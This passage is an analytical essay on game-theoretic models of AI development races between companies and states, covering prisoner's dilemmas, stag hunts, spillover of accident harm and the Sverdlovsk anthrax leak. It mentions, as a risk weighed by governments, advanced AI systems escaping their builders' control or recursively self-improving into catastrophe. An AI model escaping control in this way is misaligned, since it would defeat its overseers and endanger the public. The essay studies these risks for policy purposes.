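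| Setback risk of 60% | Company 2 is safe | Company 2 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 is safe** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **Company 1 is unsafe** | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

A company does better by being unsafe whether its rival is safe (60 against 50) or unsafe (30 against 0). But both companies do better if both are safe (50 each) than if both are unsafe (30 each). So the game is a prisoner's dilemma, although no company is hurt by another's accident.

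The result depends on the setback probability, *p*, and on the speed of an unsafe company, *v*. Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*, which is 33% when *v* is 1.5. But passing that threshold isn't enough to make companies choose safety. Han and colleagues simulated 100 competitors who tend to copy whoever earns more, and safety prevailed only if *p* was greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*), which is 78% for the same *v*.

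The higher figure, a 78% risk of a setback, is also the point above which a company would choose safety if it thought its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe company gets 50 if its rival is safe and nothing if its rival is unsafe. An unsafe company gets 150 against a safe rival or 75 against an unsafe one, multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. The two choices are equal when that chance is 50/225, or 22%. When the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, the competitors all cut corners and all do worse than if none of them had. With five competitors the upper limit rises to 94%, because a single reckless company can take the prize from the rest.

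Han and colleagues model retaliation by including a company that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. This doesn't help much in a short race, because one safe step at the start is enough to lose the prize. Retaliation works better when the race is so long that the prize adds little to each step's income. Safe companies and those that copy their rivals then take over even at a setback risk of 60%.

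The model assumes that if an unsafe winner suffers a setback, the prize disappears and the safe company that came second gets nothing. This may make racing look more attractive than it is. If the surviving company collected the prize instead, then at a setback risk of 60%, a safe company facing an unsafe rival could expect 60 per step, compared with 48 if it became unsafe too. Its best response would be to stay safe and wait. A state whose rival had wrecked its own AI project would probably gain at least part of the advantage, so the model may underestimate how much private harm deters racing.

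Han and colleagues also tried letting the setback damage the safe rival. In a short race the thresholds did not change, because a safe company that has already lost the prize has almost no other earnings at stake. They measure social welfare as the competitors' average earnings, which leaves out any harm to people outside the race.

The original model also lets every company compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version that arranges the competitors in networks. Placing them on a grid, where each had four neighbors, changed very little. Unsafe behavior fell markedly when a few competitors had many rivals and most had only a few, which suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry through its best-connected members. This would probably not help much between governments,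 because too few states are at the frontier of AI.

### What people do in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the game online. They analyzed the choices of 338 participants, who each ran a company and mostly played in pairs. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 points. A company that always chose the unsafe step faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of a setback, depending on its group, and the risk was proportionally lower for a company that chose it less often.

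At the 90% level, two companies that always played safe over nine rounds would earn 59 points each, while two that always played unsafe would average about 7. Participants still chose the unsafe step often. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, though they had predicted one beforehand. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict unsafe choices either.

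The best predictor of a participant's choice was the rival's previous choice. Among participants who were level in the race and had played safe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Participants who had fallen behind also took more risks. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect.

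The rules may explain some of this. Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, so a losing company risks nothing by cutting corners unless it catches up. A real accident could ruin the second-place company as easily as the leader. The players were also strangers on the internet with small sums at stake, whereas a government would be deciding about its own country. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that they ignore danger to themselves.

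*Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the exercise with language models as players. The models differed widely in how they responded to risk and to their opponents. Some recited the rules correctly but lost track of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about strategy.

### Who in the state suffers, and who decides

Garfinkel's airline passenger benefits from the trip and would also die in a crash. In a state, the people who gain from a system may not be the ones an accident harms. The country in the earlier example should refuse to build a system worth $300 billion with an expected accident cost of $500 billion. But if its leaders receive half the gain, as power and prestige, and expect to bear a tenth of the damage, they compare a $150 billion gain with a $50 billion loss and build it.

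The Soviet biological weapons program is one such case. In the spring of 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the official Soviet count was 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records and the true number remains unknown. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, put the deaths at 68 or more. The known victims lived in and around the city.

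The Soviet government blamed tainted meat and kept to that story for more than a decade. Boris Yeltsin, who ran the region for the Communist Party at the time, said years later that the head of the KGB had ordered the production facilities scrapped. Yeltsin believed this had happened, but the laboratories "were simply moved to another oblast [region]". Wampler and Blanton describe a new plant at Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan, that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Its strain was three times as lethal as the one from Sverdlovsk. Yeltsin banned the program in 1992, as president of Russia, and promised pensions to the victims' families, who had apparently not received them by 2001.

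The accident led the Soviet Union to move the work from a large city to a remote one, but the program continued. The expected damage was much larger than the 68 deaths that occurred. According to the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), thousands would have died if the wind had been blowing toward the city center. This makes it harder to reconcile the Soviet decision with the self-interest argument by saying that 68 deaths were few beside the value that Soviet leaders placed on the weapon.

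Secrecy reduced the accident's consequences for the people in charge. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and its program violated that treaty for more than fifteen years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. An honest account of the leak would have exposed the violation. An arms race does not easily explain why the program survived. The United States decided in 1969 to end its own offensive program, at about the time the Soviet government was setting up a much larger one (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Soviet planners may not have believed that the Americans had really stopped.

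A government that lost control of an AI system inside its own ministries would have similar reasons to hide it, especially if it had promised other states that its work was safe. Voters who never heard of the accident could not punish their leaders for it, and other builders could not learn from it. A free press and elections should make leaders face more of the consequences, though democracies keep such risks secret too, as in the Greenland case.

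Companies create the same gap between those who decide and those who suffer, even when the harm stays within one country. A company can lose no more than it owns, so any damage beyond that falls on others in its country. If a company worth $100 billion took a 10% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage, its expected loss would be $10 billion, while the country's would be $500 billion. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that AI companies count only their own lost profits in a disaster, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted society's losses. A government can close this gap by regulating, and it has a selfish reason to do so, but it has to understand the danger at least as well as the companies do.

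### Misjudged risks and feared rivals

Even a government that cares about all its citizens may get the odds wrong. If the true chance of an accident is 10% and the government believes it is 4%, it builds the system in the example and can expect to lose $200 billion. A state that overestimates the risk and builds nothing loses only the opportunity. If several states estimate the same risk separately, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one that underestimated it most.

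Airlines have learned from millions of flights how often planes crash. Nobody has comparable experience with losing control of a highly capable AI system, so a state might learn the true odds only from an accident.

Fear of a rival can make a state build even when it has judged the odds correctly. Suppose a rival will build the system if this state doesn't, and the rival's success would cost this state $400 billion in lost trade and security. Building first brings $300 billion in gains (*b*) and $500 billion in expected accident damage (*k*). The expected loss of $200 billion is smaller than the $400 billion loss from letting the rival succeed, so the state builds a system it would have refused to build without a rival. In general, the state holds back only if *k* is greater than *b* plus the cost of the rival's success. If two states each reason this way, both may race to build and risk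 an accident that neither would have risked alone.

Private harm limits this fear, however, because the rival runs the same kind of risk. If the rival's project had a 60% chance of ending in an accident that ruined it, the expected cost of letting the rival go first would fall from $400 billion to $160 billion, and waiting would be the better choice. So a high risk of private harm discourages a state from building and makes its rival's attempt less frightening. This works only if governments believe the risk is high. A government will build anyway if it trusts its own engineers to prevent an accident and expects its rival to avoid one by luck.

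### What a rival wants

A state has little reason to prevent an accident that would harm only its rival. If its researchers discovered a flaw likely to make the rival's system fail, the state would lose a competitive advantage by telling the rival and would protect nobody at home. A government that cared only about winning might even hope for the accident. Two states that feared only their own accidents would therefore have little interest in inspecting each other's laboratories for safety or paying each other to be careful, except to slow the other down.

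The American response to Sverdlovsk followed this pattern. American officials were concerned with what the outbreak revealed about Soviet weapons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration made it a major part of its case that the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty. The two governments were not arguing about the safety of the people who lived near the compound.

A rival might still want to prevent a domestic accident if the damage could spread later. A government that lost its tax office to a faulty system would be a weaker competitor. If that government also had nuclear weapons and was close to collapse, its rivals would have good reason to help, but the accident would then no longer harm only the state that built the system.

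## How the game changes as harm spreads

A state that fears only its own accident has little reason to care how carefully its rival works. Once some of the damage crosses the border, it has more reason to care, and the game between the two states can change. The study by Abraham and colleagues reduces the decision to race to a single comparison.

### The RAND model

Two countries choose, each without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by doing less work to reduce risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff *B*, the benefit of using AGI that someone else built. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c*,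 whoever wins.

The study works in symbols, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.2. Two countries at the same pace can each expect 60. If one accelerates, it can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 before costs, and the slower country can expect 36. Accelerating against a slow rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff from 60 to 84, and accelerating against a fast rival raises it from 36 to 60. Both gains are 24. In general, the gain is

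*G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference that winning makes.

The cost does depend on the rival. If the rival is slow, accelerating creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, so it pays only if *G* is greater than *c*. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear *c* anyway, and accelerating pays however large *c* is. (*c* drops out of the decision, an effect that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the center of its argument.)

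This gives two possible games. If *c* is less than *G*, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, although both countries would prefer that neither did. With *c* at 20:

| Expected cost of 20 | Country 2 goes slowly | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 goes slowly** | 60, 60 | 16, 64 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 64, 16 | 40, 40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater than *G*, a country does best to match its rival. With *c* at 40:

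| Expected cost of 40 | Country 2 goes slowly | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 goes slowly** | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

Accelerating against a slow rival now lowers a country's payoff from 60 to 44, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because slowing down alone would lower a country's payoff from 20 to −4. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as the stag hunt.

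A change in *G* can also change which game is being played. If the prize for being first were 200 instead of 100, *G* would be 54, and a cost of 40 would no longer prevent a dilemma. If cutting corners gave only a small advantage, with *x* at 0.4, *G* would be 8, and even a cost of 10 would produce a coordination game.

Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with some income from ordinary AI along the way. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and fast and slow development earn the same until then. If each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, cooperation holds as long as *c* is greater than a tenth of *G*, or 2.4 in the example. A country that cheats has only a 10% chance of getting AGI before its rival notices and responds, and after that both countries bear the danger until AGI arrives.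 Repeated choices make restraint much easier to sustain, provided the rival notices cheating within one round.

In the one-round model, restraint is the only equilibrium if the slower country is more likely to win (*x* above 0.5). The study treats this as a reversal of how races normally work. Without that reversal, a country in the model has no incentive to hold back while its rival races, however terrible the accident.

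### Adding the spillover share

That last result comes from the assumption that both countries suffer equally. The extension below, which is not part of the RAND study, relaxes that assumption. A state that accelerates still bears *c* once. A state that goes slowly while its rival accelerates bears *s* × *c*, where *s* is the spillover share. When *s* is 1, the extension matches the RAND model.

Accelerating against a slow rival still pays only if *G* is greater than *c*. Against a fast rival, a state that also accelerates goes from bearing *sc* to bearing *c*. The move adds (1 − *s*)*c* to its expected damage, so it pays only if *G* is greater than (1 − *s*)*c*. There are now three possible games:

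- If *c* is less than *G*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *c* is between *G* and *G*/(1 − *s*), it is a stag hunt.
- If *c* is greater than *G*/(1 − *s*), restraint is dominant, and each state holds back whatever its rival does.

The table gives one state's expected payoffs, with *G* still at 24.

| *c* | *s* | Both slow | It alone accelerates | Rival alone accelerates | Both accelerate | Game |
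|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 44 | 36 | 20 | Restraint dominant |
| 40 | 0.5 | 60 | 44 | 16 | 20 | Stag hunt |
| 40 | 1 | 60 | 44 | −4 | 20 | Stag hunt |
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 64 | 36 | 40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 64 | 26 | 40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 1 | 60 | 64 | 16 | 40 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the first three rows, *s* changes only the payoff of the state that stays slow while its rival races. If harm is private, that state gets 36 by staying slow and 20 by racing too, so it can let the rival take the risk. If half the harm spreads, it gets only 16 by staying slow, so it does better to race.

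The stag hunt disappears when *s* is 0, because the lower and upper limits for *c* are then both 24. The upper limit rises to 48 when *s* is 0.5 and 240 when *s* is 0.9, and there is no upper limit when *s* is 1. The imaginary mix of accidents used earlier gave an average *s* of 0.88, which puts the upper limit at 200. Making the rarest and worst accident a hundred times rarer lowered the average to 0.26, which would put the limit at about 32. People who disagree about the chance of a global accident may therefore disagree about whether a state should ever hold back alone, even if they agree about everything else.

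Restraint also requires more trust when more of the harm is shared. In the stag hunt, a state should go slowly only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 1 − (*c* − *G*)/(*sc*). With *c* at 40, this threshold is 20% if *s* is 0.5 and 60% if *s* is 1. A worse accident lowers the threshold. When harm is fully shared, the threshold is *G*/*c*, so an expected cost of 240 would lower it to 10%.

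If *s* is above 1, a state that holds back suffers more from its rival's accident than it would if it were racing too, perhaps because it would have no advanced AI to defend itself with. If *s* is 2 and *c* is 40, the state needs to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. With *s* at 2, the required confidence never falls below 50%, however large *c* is.

The two states need not be equally exposed. Suppose a rival's accident would do 20% as much damage to an isolated state as its own accident would, and 80% as much to a well-connected state. With *c* at 40, racing against a rival that also races would add 32 to the isolated state's expected damage, more than the gain of 24, so the isolated state holds back whatever its rival does. The connected state would race if its rival did, but it expects the isolated state to hold back, so it holds back too. Mutual restraint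 is then the only equilibrium.

### The prize is an externality too

In the last three rows of the table, where *c* is 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at every value of *s*, including 0. When harm is private and one state accelerates, its rival suffers no accident damage, but the rival's expected payoff still falls from 60 to 36. The prizes always add up to 120, so the state that accelerates only takes 24 from its rival and gives up 20 to do so. The race between companies in Han and colleagues' model was a dilemma for the same reason, even though an accident there hurt only the company that caused it.

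Even if accidents couldn't spread, or each builder had to pay for the damage it did abroad, a state would still race if the prize was large enough, because it would ignore its rival's loss of the prize. Any payment for restraint would have to cover that loss as well.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the two effects separately for companies. Gan models three labs racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. In the main scenario, the labs race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes to research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

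Gan then removes the contest for the prize and the shared danger one at a time. Removing the contest first shrinks the gap in risk between racing and the common limit by more than 90%. The order matters, and averaged over both orders the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The method favours a large share for the contest, because Gan assumes how fast the labs race and then sets the strength of the contest to match. Still, the results show that a contest can drive much of a race even when everyone shares the danger.

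### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

Both the RAND model and the extension assume that a state already racing suffers no additional harm if its rival races too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one and that this would change the game. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, works out how much the game would change.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better one, which in turn designs a better one. In Conitzer's game, each of two players decides whether to start this process. A player that does gains 1, and each process that starts causes expected damage *r* to each player, so the harm is fully shared. If the two risks add up, two processes cause each player expected damage of 2*r*.

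When *r* is 1/4, both players start, and each ends up with 1/2 instead of 0 because its gain of 1 is larger than the damage of 1/2 from the two processes. When *r* is 3/4, starting is still dominant, but each player ends up with −1/2 when both could have had 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When *r* is 3/2, a player loses more than it gains by starting, whatever the other does, so restraint is dominant. The game is not a stag hunt at any level of risk.

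The game becomes a stag hunt if the risks don't add up, for example because such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. A second process then doesn't add to the danger. With *r* at 3/2, a player whose rival has already started gets −1/2 by starting too and −3/2 by holding back. If neither starts, both get 0. Conitzer compares this with two tenants of a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable material. Neither would light a candle if living there alone. But if one tenant lights candles every evening, the other may as well do the same, since a second tenant's candles don't change whether the house burns.

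Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the equilibrium where both tenants light candles, and suggests habit might explain it. Perhaps the tenants have always burned tiny candles safely, but today the shop has only huge ones. AI developers have likewise grown used to everyone pressing ahead with systems that were not very dangerous.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. Where it lies depends on why a system might escape control. If the cause is a deep difficulty that every developer faces, two projects will probably succeed or fail together. If it is a skipped test or a careless engineer, each project adds its own danger. Suppose each of two racers has a separate 15% chance of causing a global catastrophe that can happen only once. Together they have a 27.75% chance. If one stops while the other continues, the chance falls to 15%, a drop equal to 85%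 of the risk that the first would pose alone. In the RAND example, with fully shared harm, restraint would then be dominant once *c* passed about 28, and the stag hunt would cover only the range from 24 to 28. Globally shared harm therefore produces a stag hunt mainly when the rivals' accidents have a common cause.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar set of three regions in a model where two firms can change speed at any moment. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium, even though the harm is fully shared. If one firm pauses, its rival is left alone in front, and the rival's speed then determines the danger to both, which gives the rival a reason to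 slow down. The one-round models leave this out because no player can respond to another's pause. Firms can respond only to a pause they can see, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while.

### A cautious state that can still win

Roussel and colleagues also assume that a catastrophe harms both states, but in their model a state may pause even if its rival races. Each of two states chooses to race toward superintelligence or to pause to make its system as safe as possible. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. After a safe victory, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A *W* of 1 means that the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*, measured in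 multiples of the winner's prize. *C* is the damage if a catastrophe happens, whereas the RAND study's *c* is the damage multiplied by its probability.

The remaining ingredients are the gap in capability between the states and a measure of technological uncertainty, which determines how much the result depends on luck. Depending on these numbers, the states find themselves in one of four worlds:

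- In Preemption, both states race, and this is the only stable outcome. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In Trust, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Subversion, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races, hoping to overtake it.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and the uncertainty measure is 0.2. A racing state then beats a pausing one 68% of the time. The formulas in the paper's appendix give a Preemption world if a catastrophe would cost less than about 0.76 times the prize. Between 0.76 and about 2.16 the states are in the Trust world, and above 2.16 each pauses even if the other races. With a cost of 1.5, the payoffs are these:

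| Catastrophe cost of 1.5 prizes | State 2 pauses | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.17, 0.42 |
| **State 1 races** | 0.42, 0.17 | 0.20, 0.20 |

The upper limit exists because the danger comes only from the winner's system. A state that pauses while its rival races still wins 32% of the time, and the world is then safe. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 10%, and a state that fears catastrophe enough will accept a lower chance of winning in return. In the RAND model, by contrast, a careful country that wins against a reckless rival suffers the harm *c* anyway, so its care does not protect it.

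Suppose *c* in the RAND example fell on both countries only if an accelerating country won. With *x* at 0.2, accelerating alone would then add 0.8*c* to a country's expected damage, and accelerating when the other country also does would add 0.2*c*. The game would be a dilemma if *c* were below 30 and a stag hunt if it were between 30 and 120. Above 120, restraint would be dominant.

All of these versions compare *G* with how much of its own expected damage a state would avoid by stopping while its rival continues. That amount depends partly on the spillover share. The table uses the RAND example, with *G* at 24 and *x* at 0.2.

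| Assumption about the accident | Damage a state avoids by stopping alone | Range of *c* that gives a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Private harm | *c* | None |
| Half the harm spreads; a second racer adds nothing | 0.5*c* | 24 to 48 |
| Fully shared; a second racer adds nothing | 0 | Everything above 24 |
| Fully shared; two separate risks of 15% | 0.85*c* | 24 to 28 |
| Fully shared; only the winner's system is dangerous | 0.2*c* | 30 to 120 |

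How plausible the Leuven assumption is depends on whether the first superintelligence would let its owner stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. In that case, a careful winner would make the world safe, but if the loser could finish its own reckless system a year later, the danger would return. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their model, which ends when one state succeeds.

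The result also depends on what a pause means. In this model, one of two pausing states still builds superintelligence safely, so a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each. Under a lasting ban, neither state could win, so each would get 0. A state that raced alone would be certain to win and could expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so the ban would be stable only if the loss from a catastrophe were more than about 5.7 times the prize. No loss would be large enough to make a state pause while the other raced, because its pause would no longer reduce the danger. The paper's case for a moratorium is therefore stronger for a pause that ends in safe development than for a permanent ban.

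With the other numbers unchanged, the Trust world disappears once the stronger state would win more than about 64% of the time if both states behaved alike. Suppose it would win 73% of the time. If the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 0.70 times the value of the prize, both states race. Between 0.70 and 1.57, the stronger state pauses, since it would still win 56% of the time against a racing rival, and the weaker state races. Above 1.57, both pause, because the stronger state pauses whatever the weaker one does, and the weaker state then does better by pausing too. American developers are some months ahead of Chinese ones, but nobody knows how that lead translates into a chance of winning.

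Uncertainty also has a large effect. If the measure of uncertainty is 0.1 instead of 0.2, equally capable states are in the Trust world when the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of the prize. With less uncertainty, extra speed wins the race more reliably, so it takes a much worse catastrophe to make a state pause.

### The trust dilemma and the size of the prize

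People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, one that even nuclear weapons could not offset, and that states put their own survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions but argue that they are reasons not to race. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the strongest armies could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. And the few people who commanded it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could end democracy in the country that won the race.

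If racing is this dangerous, each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and races only if it expects its rival to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, mutual cooperation gives each state 10 and mutual defection gives each 1. A state that defects alone gets 2 and leaves its partner with 0. With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to cooperate, whereas the hunters in the earlier example needed a chance of two in three. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation, because mutual defection is so much worse than mutual cooperation.

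Some dangers on their list would spread further than others. A war would hurt both sides and probably other states, while the loss of democracy would fall mainly on the state that built the system. Neither is an accident, but both enter a state's calculation in the same way as one. A danger that falls mostly at home makes racing less attractive without making it any worse to stand aside, so it moves the game toward dominant restraint. Concentration of power has this effect only if the people deciding see it as a harm. A leader who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit of winning.

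Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state races. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and it regards Chinese dominance as equally bad. A government that cares only about the survival of its own state will build the system, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back if inspections in China lowered its estimate from 20% to 5%, even if they had not ruled out cheating.

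Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, is less optimistic about how long inspections would work. In Gan's example, two countries pause when the follower is six months behind the leader. Each would gain by advancing in secret, so monitoring has to deter cheating as well as reassure the other side. The agreement can hold as long as enough monitoring costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. But both countries keep accumulating computing power during the pause, so a secret advance takes less and less time. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start, but fewer than six after two years. With these illustrative figures, the agreement can hold for about 19 months. It can hold for about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, and it can't hold at all if monitoring costs twice as much. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

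A more basic objection is that the prize may look too large for both governments to prefer mutual restraint to their own victory, as Katzke and Futerman's argument requires. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. An influential 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman includes this attitude as "enmity". *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that enmity measures how a competitor ranks a rival's victory against a disaster. At the maximum, the competitor regards the two as equally bad. Roussel and colleagues deliberately allow a catastrophe to be worse than defeat, and their Trust world would not exist without this assumption.

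A decisive military advantage makes both an accident and defeat worse, so it raises both *c* and *G*. Suppose a government regards defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, and a slow country would win only 20% of the time against a fast one. By the RAND formula, accelerating cuts the chance of defeat by 30 percentage points, so the game is a dilemma unless the risk of catastrophe is above 30%. If the government thinks catastrophe is ten times as bad as defeat, the threshold is 3%. Two governments that both put the risk of catastrophe at 15% could therefore disagree about whether the game is a dilemma.

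## Why a shared catastrophe may not deter a race

In the RAND model, a country whose rival is already racing has no reason to hold back if the harm is fully shared, however terrible the accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026), by the finance researcher David Tan, builds a theory on this point. Tan concludes that a worse shared catastrophe does not slow a race at all and only widens the range of cases in which states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. The main algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on what a state expects its rival to do if it waits.

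### The cancellation effect

Two states are developing AGI. The first to deploy it becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower and deploys nothing. The leader pays a cost *I* for a system worth *V*, which is safe with probability π. If it is not safe, a catastrophe costs each state *D*. Tan lets the follower keep a share of the prize but expects that share to be close to zero. If the winner takes everything, the two states can expect:

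- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, is in both lines. A state choosing between leading and following can therefore ignore it, and prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and *D* is 200, so that the expected damage is 40. A state prefers leading to following if the system is worth more than the race threshold of 12.5. But the leader does better than if nobody had deployed only if the system is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region". If the system is worth 40, the leader's expected payoff is 32 − 10 − 40 = −18 and the follower's is −40. A state that is sure one of the two will deploy therefore prefers to lead, even though it expects a loss.

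If *D* doubles to 400, the break-even threshold rises to 112.5, but the race threshold stays at 12.5. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back survives as long as its enemy also holds back. The damage from a failed first strike then counts fully against striking, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

In Tan's model, time spent on safety research raises π, quickly at first and then more slowly. If π reached 0.95, the two thresholds would be about 10.5 and 21, so the suicide region would be much narrower. Both states would gain from waiting until then, but each fears that the other won't wait.

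### Private harm closes the gap

Tan assumes that a catastrophe costs both states the same and leaves unequal damage to later research. Adding the spillover share, a step that is not in Tan's paper, relaxes this assumption. The follower now expects to lose *s*(1 − π)*D*, and the race threshold becomes

[*I* + (1 − *s*)(1 − π)*D*]/π.

The leader's break-even threshold doesn't change, because its own damage is still *D*. The joint optimum, the value above which deployment benefits the two states taken together, includes the damage to both, so (1 − *s*) becomes (1 + *s*) in the formula.

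| Spillover share | Race threshold | Leader's break-even | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |

If harm is private, all three figures are the same, and a state deploys only when doing so is worth the risk. As the harm spreads more, states deploy sooner, although they ought to wait longer. If *s* reaches 1.25, the race threshold is zero, and a state would deploy even a worthless system, because an accident with its own system would hurt it so much less than an accident with its rival's.

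Private harm closes the gap completely only because Tan's follower loses nothing after a safe deployment except the chance of the prize. Tan describes the loser of the race as giving up its sovereignty, but the formula sets the loser's payoff at zero. If defeat instead lowered the follower's payoff by 20, the race threshold would fall by 20 at every value of *s*, to 42.5 when harm is private, and the joint optimum would rise by 20. The same effect made the RAND game a prisoner's dilemma even without spillover.

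### Will the rival deploy anyway?

The follower's payoff assumes that somebody deploys. If the rival would wait as long as this state did, waiting would lead to no accident and a payoff of 0. The state would then deploy only if the system were worth more than 62.5, whether the harm was private or shared. Tan acknowledges assuming that the race is under way and that the rival will keep going, whereas in the RAND study countries choose before the race begins.

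Most governments would be somewhere between these two cases. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if this state waits. The race threshold is then

[*I* + (1 − *qs*)(1 − π)*D*]/π.

The state's decision depends only on *q*, how likely it thinks its rival is to deploy, multiplied by *s*, the share of the harm that spreads. More distrust of the rival therefore has the same effect as more harm spreading. For the system worth 40, the state deploys if *qs* is above 0.45. If all the harm spreads, it deploys when it thinks the rival is more than 45% likely to do so. If half the harm spreads, that threshold rises to 90%. If less than 45% spreads, it waits even if it is certain that the rival will deploy.

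So two states in the suicide region can avoid a race if they trust each other enough to wait, much as in a stag hunt. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would help while the rival is clearly years from being able to deploy, because a state could then weigh the risks as if it were alone. But Tan thinks monitoring could do harm near the end, because a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

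The value of *qs* also affects whether a smaller disaster would lead to restraint. Some people hope for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to frighten governments but not to ruin them, such as an AI system cutting power to hospitals while balancing the grid. Tan doubts that this would help unless it led to new rules, because a higher estimate of *D* has no effect on the race threshold. That is true if *qs* is 1, but if *qs* is 0.5, doubling *D* raises the threshold from 37.5 to 62.5, which could make both states wait. A visible accident might also lower *q*, since each government would know that the other had seen it.

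Another assumption is that the leader's deployment replaces the rival's. If the rival could still deploy afterwards, going first would add to the danger. With two independent 15% risks, the chance of a global catastrophe would rise from 15% to 27.75%, as in the earlier example.

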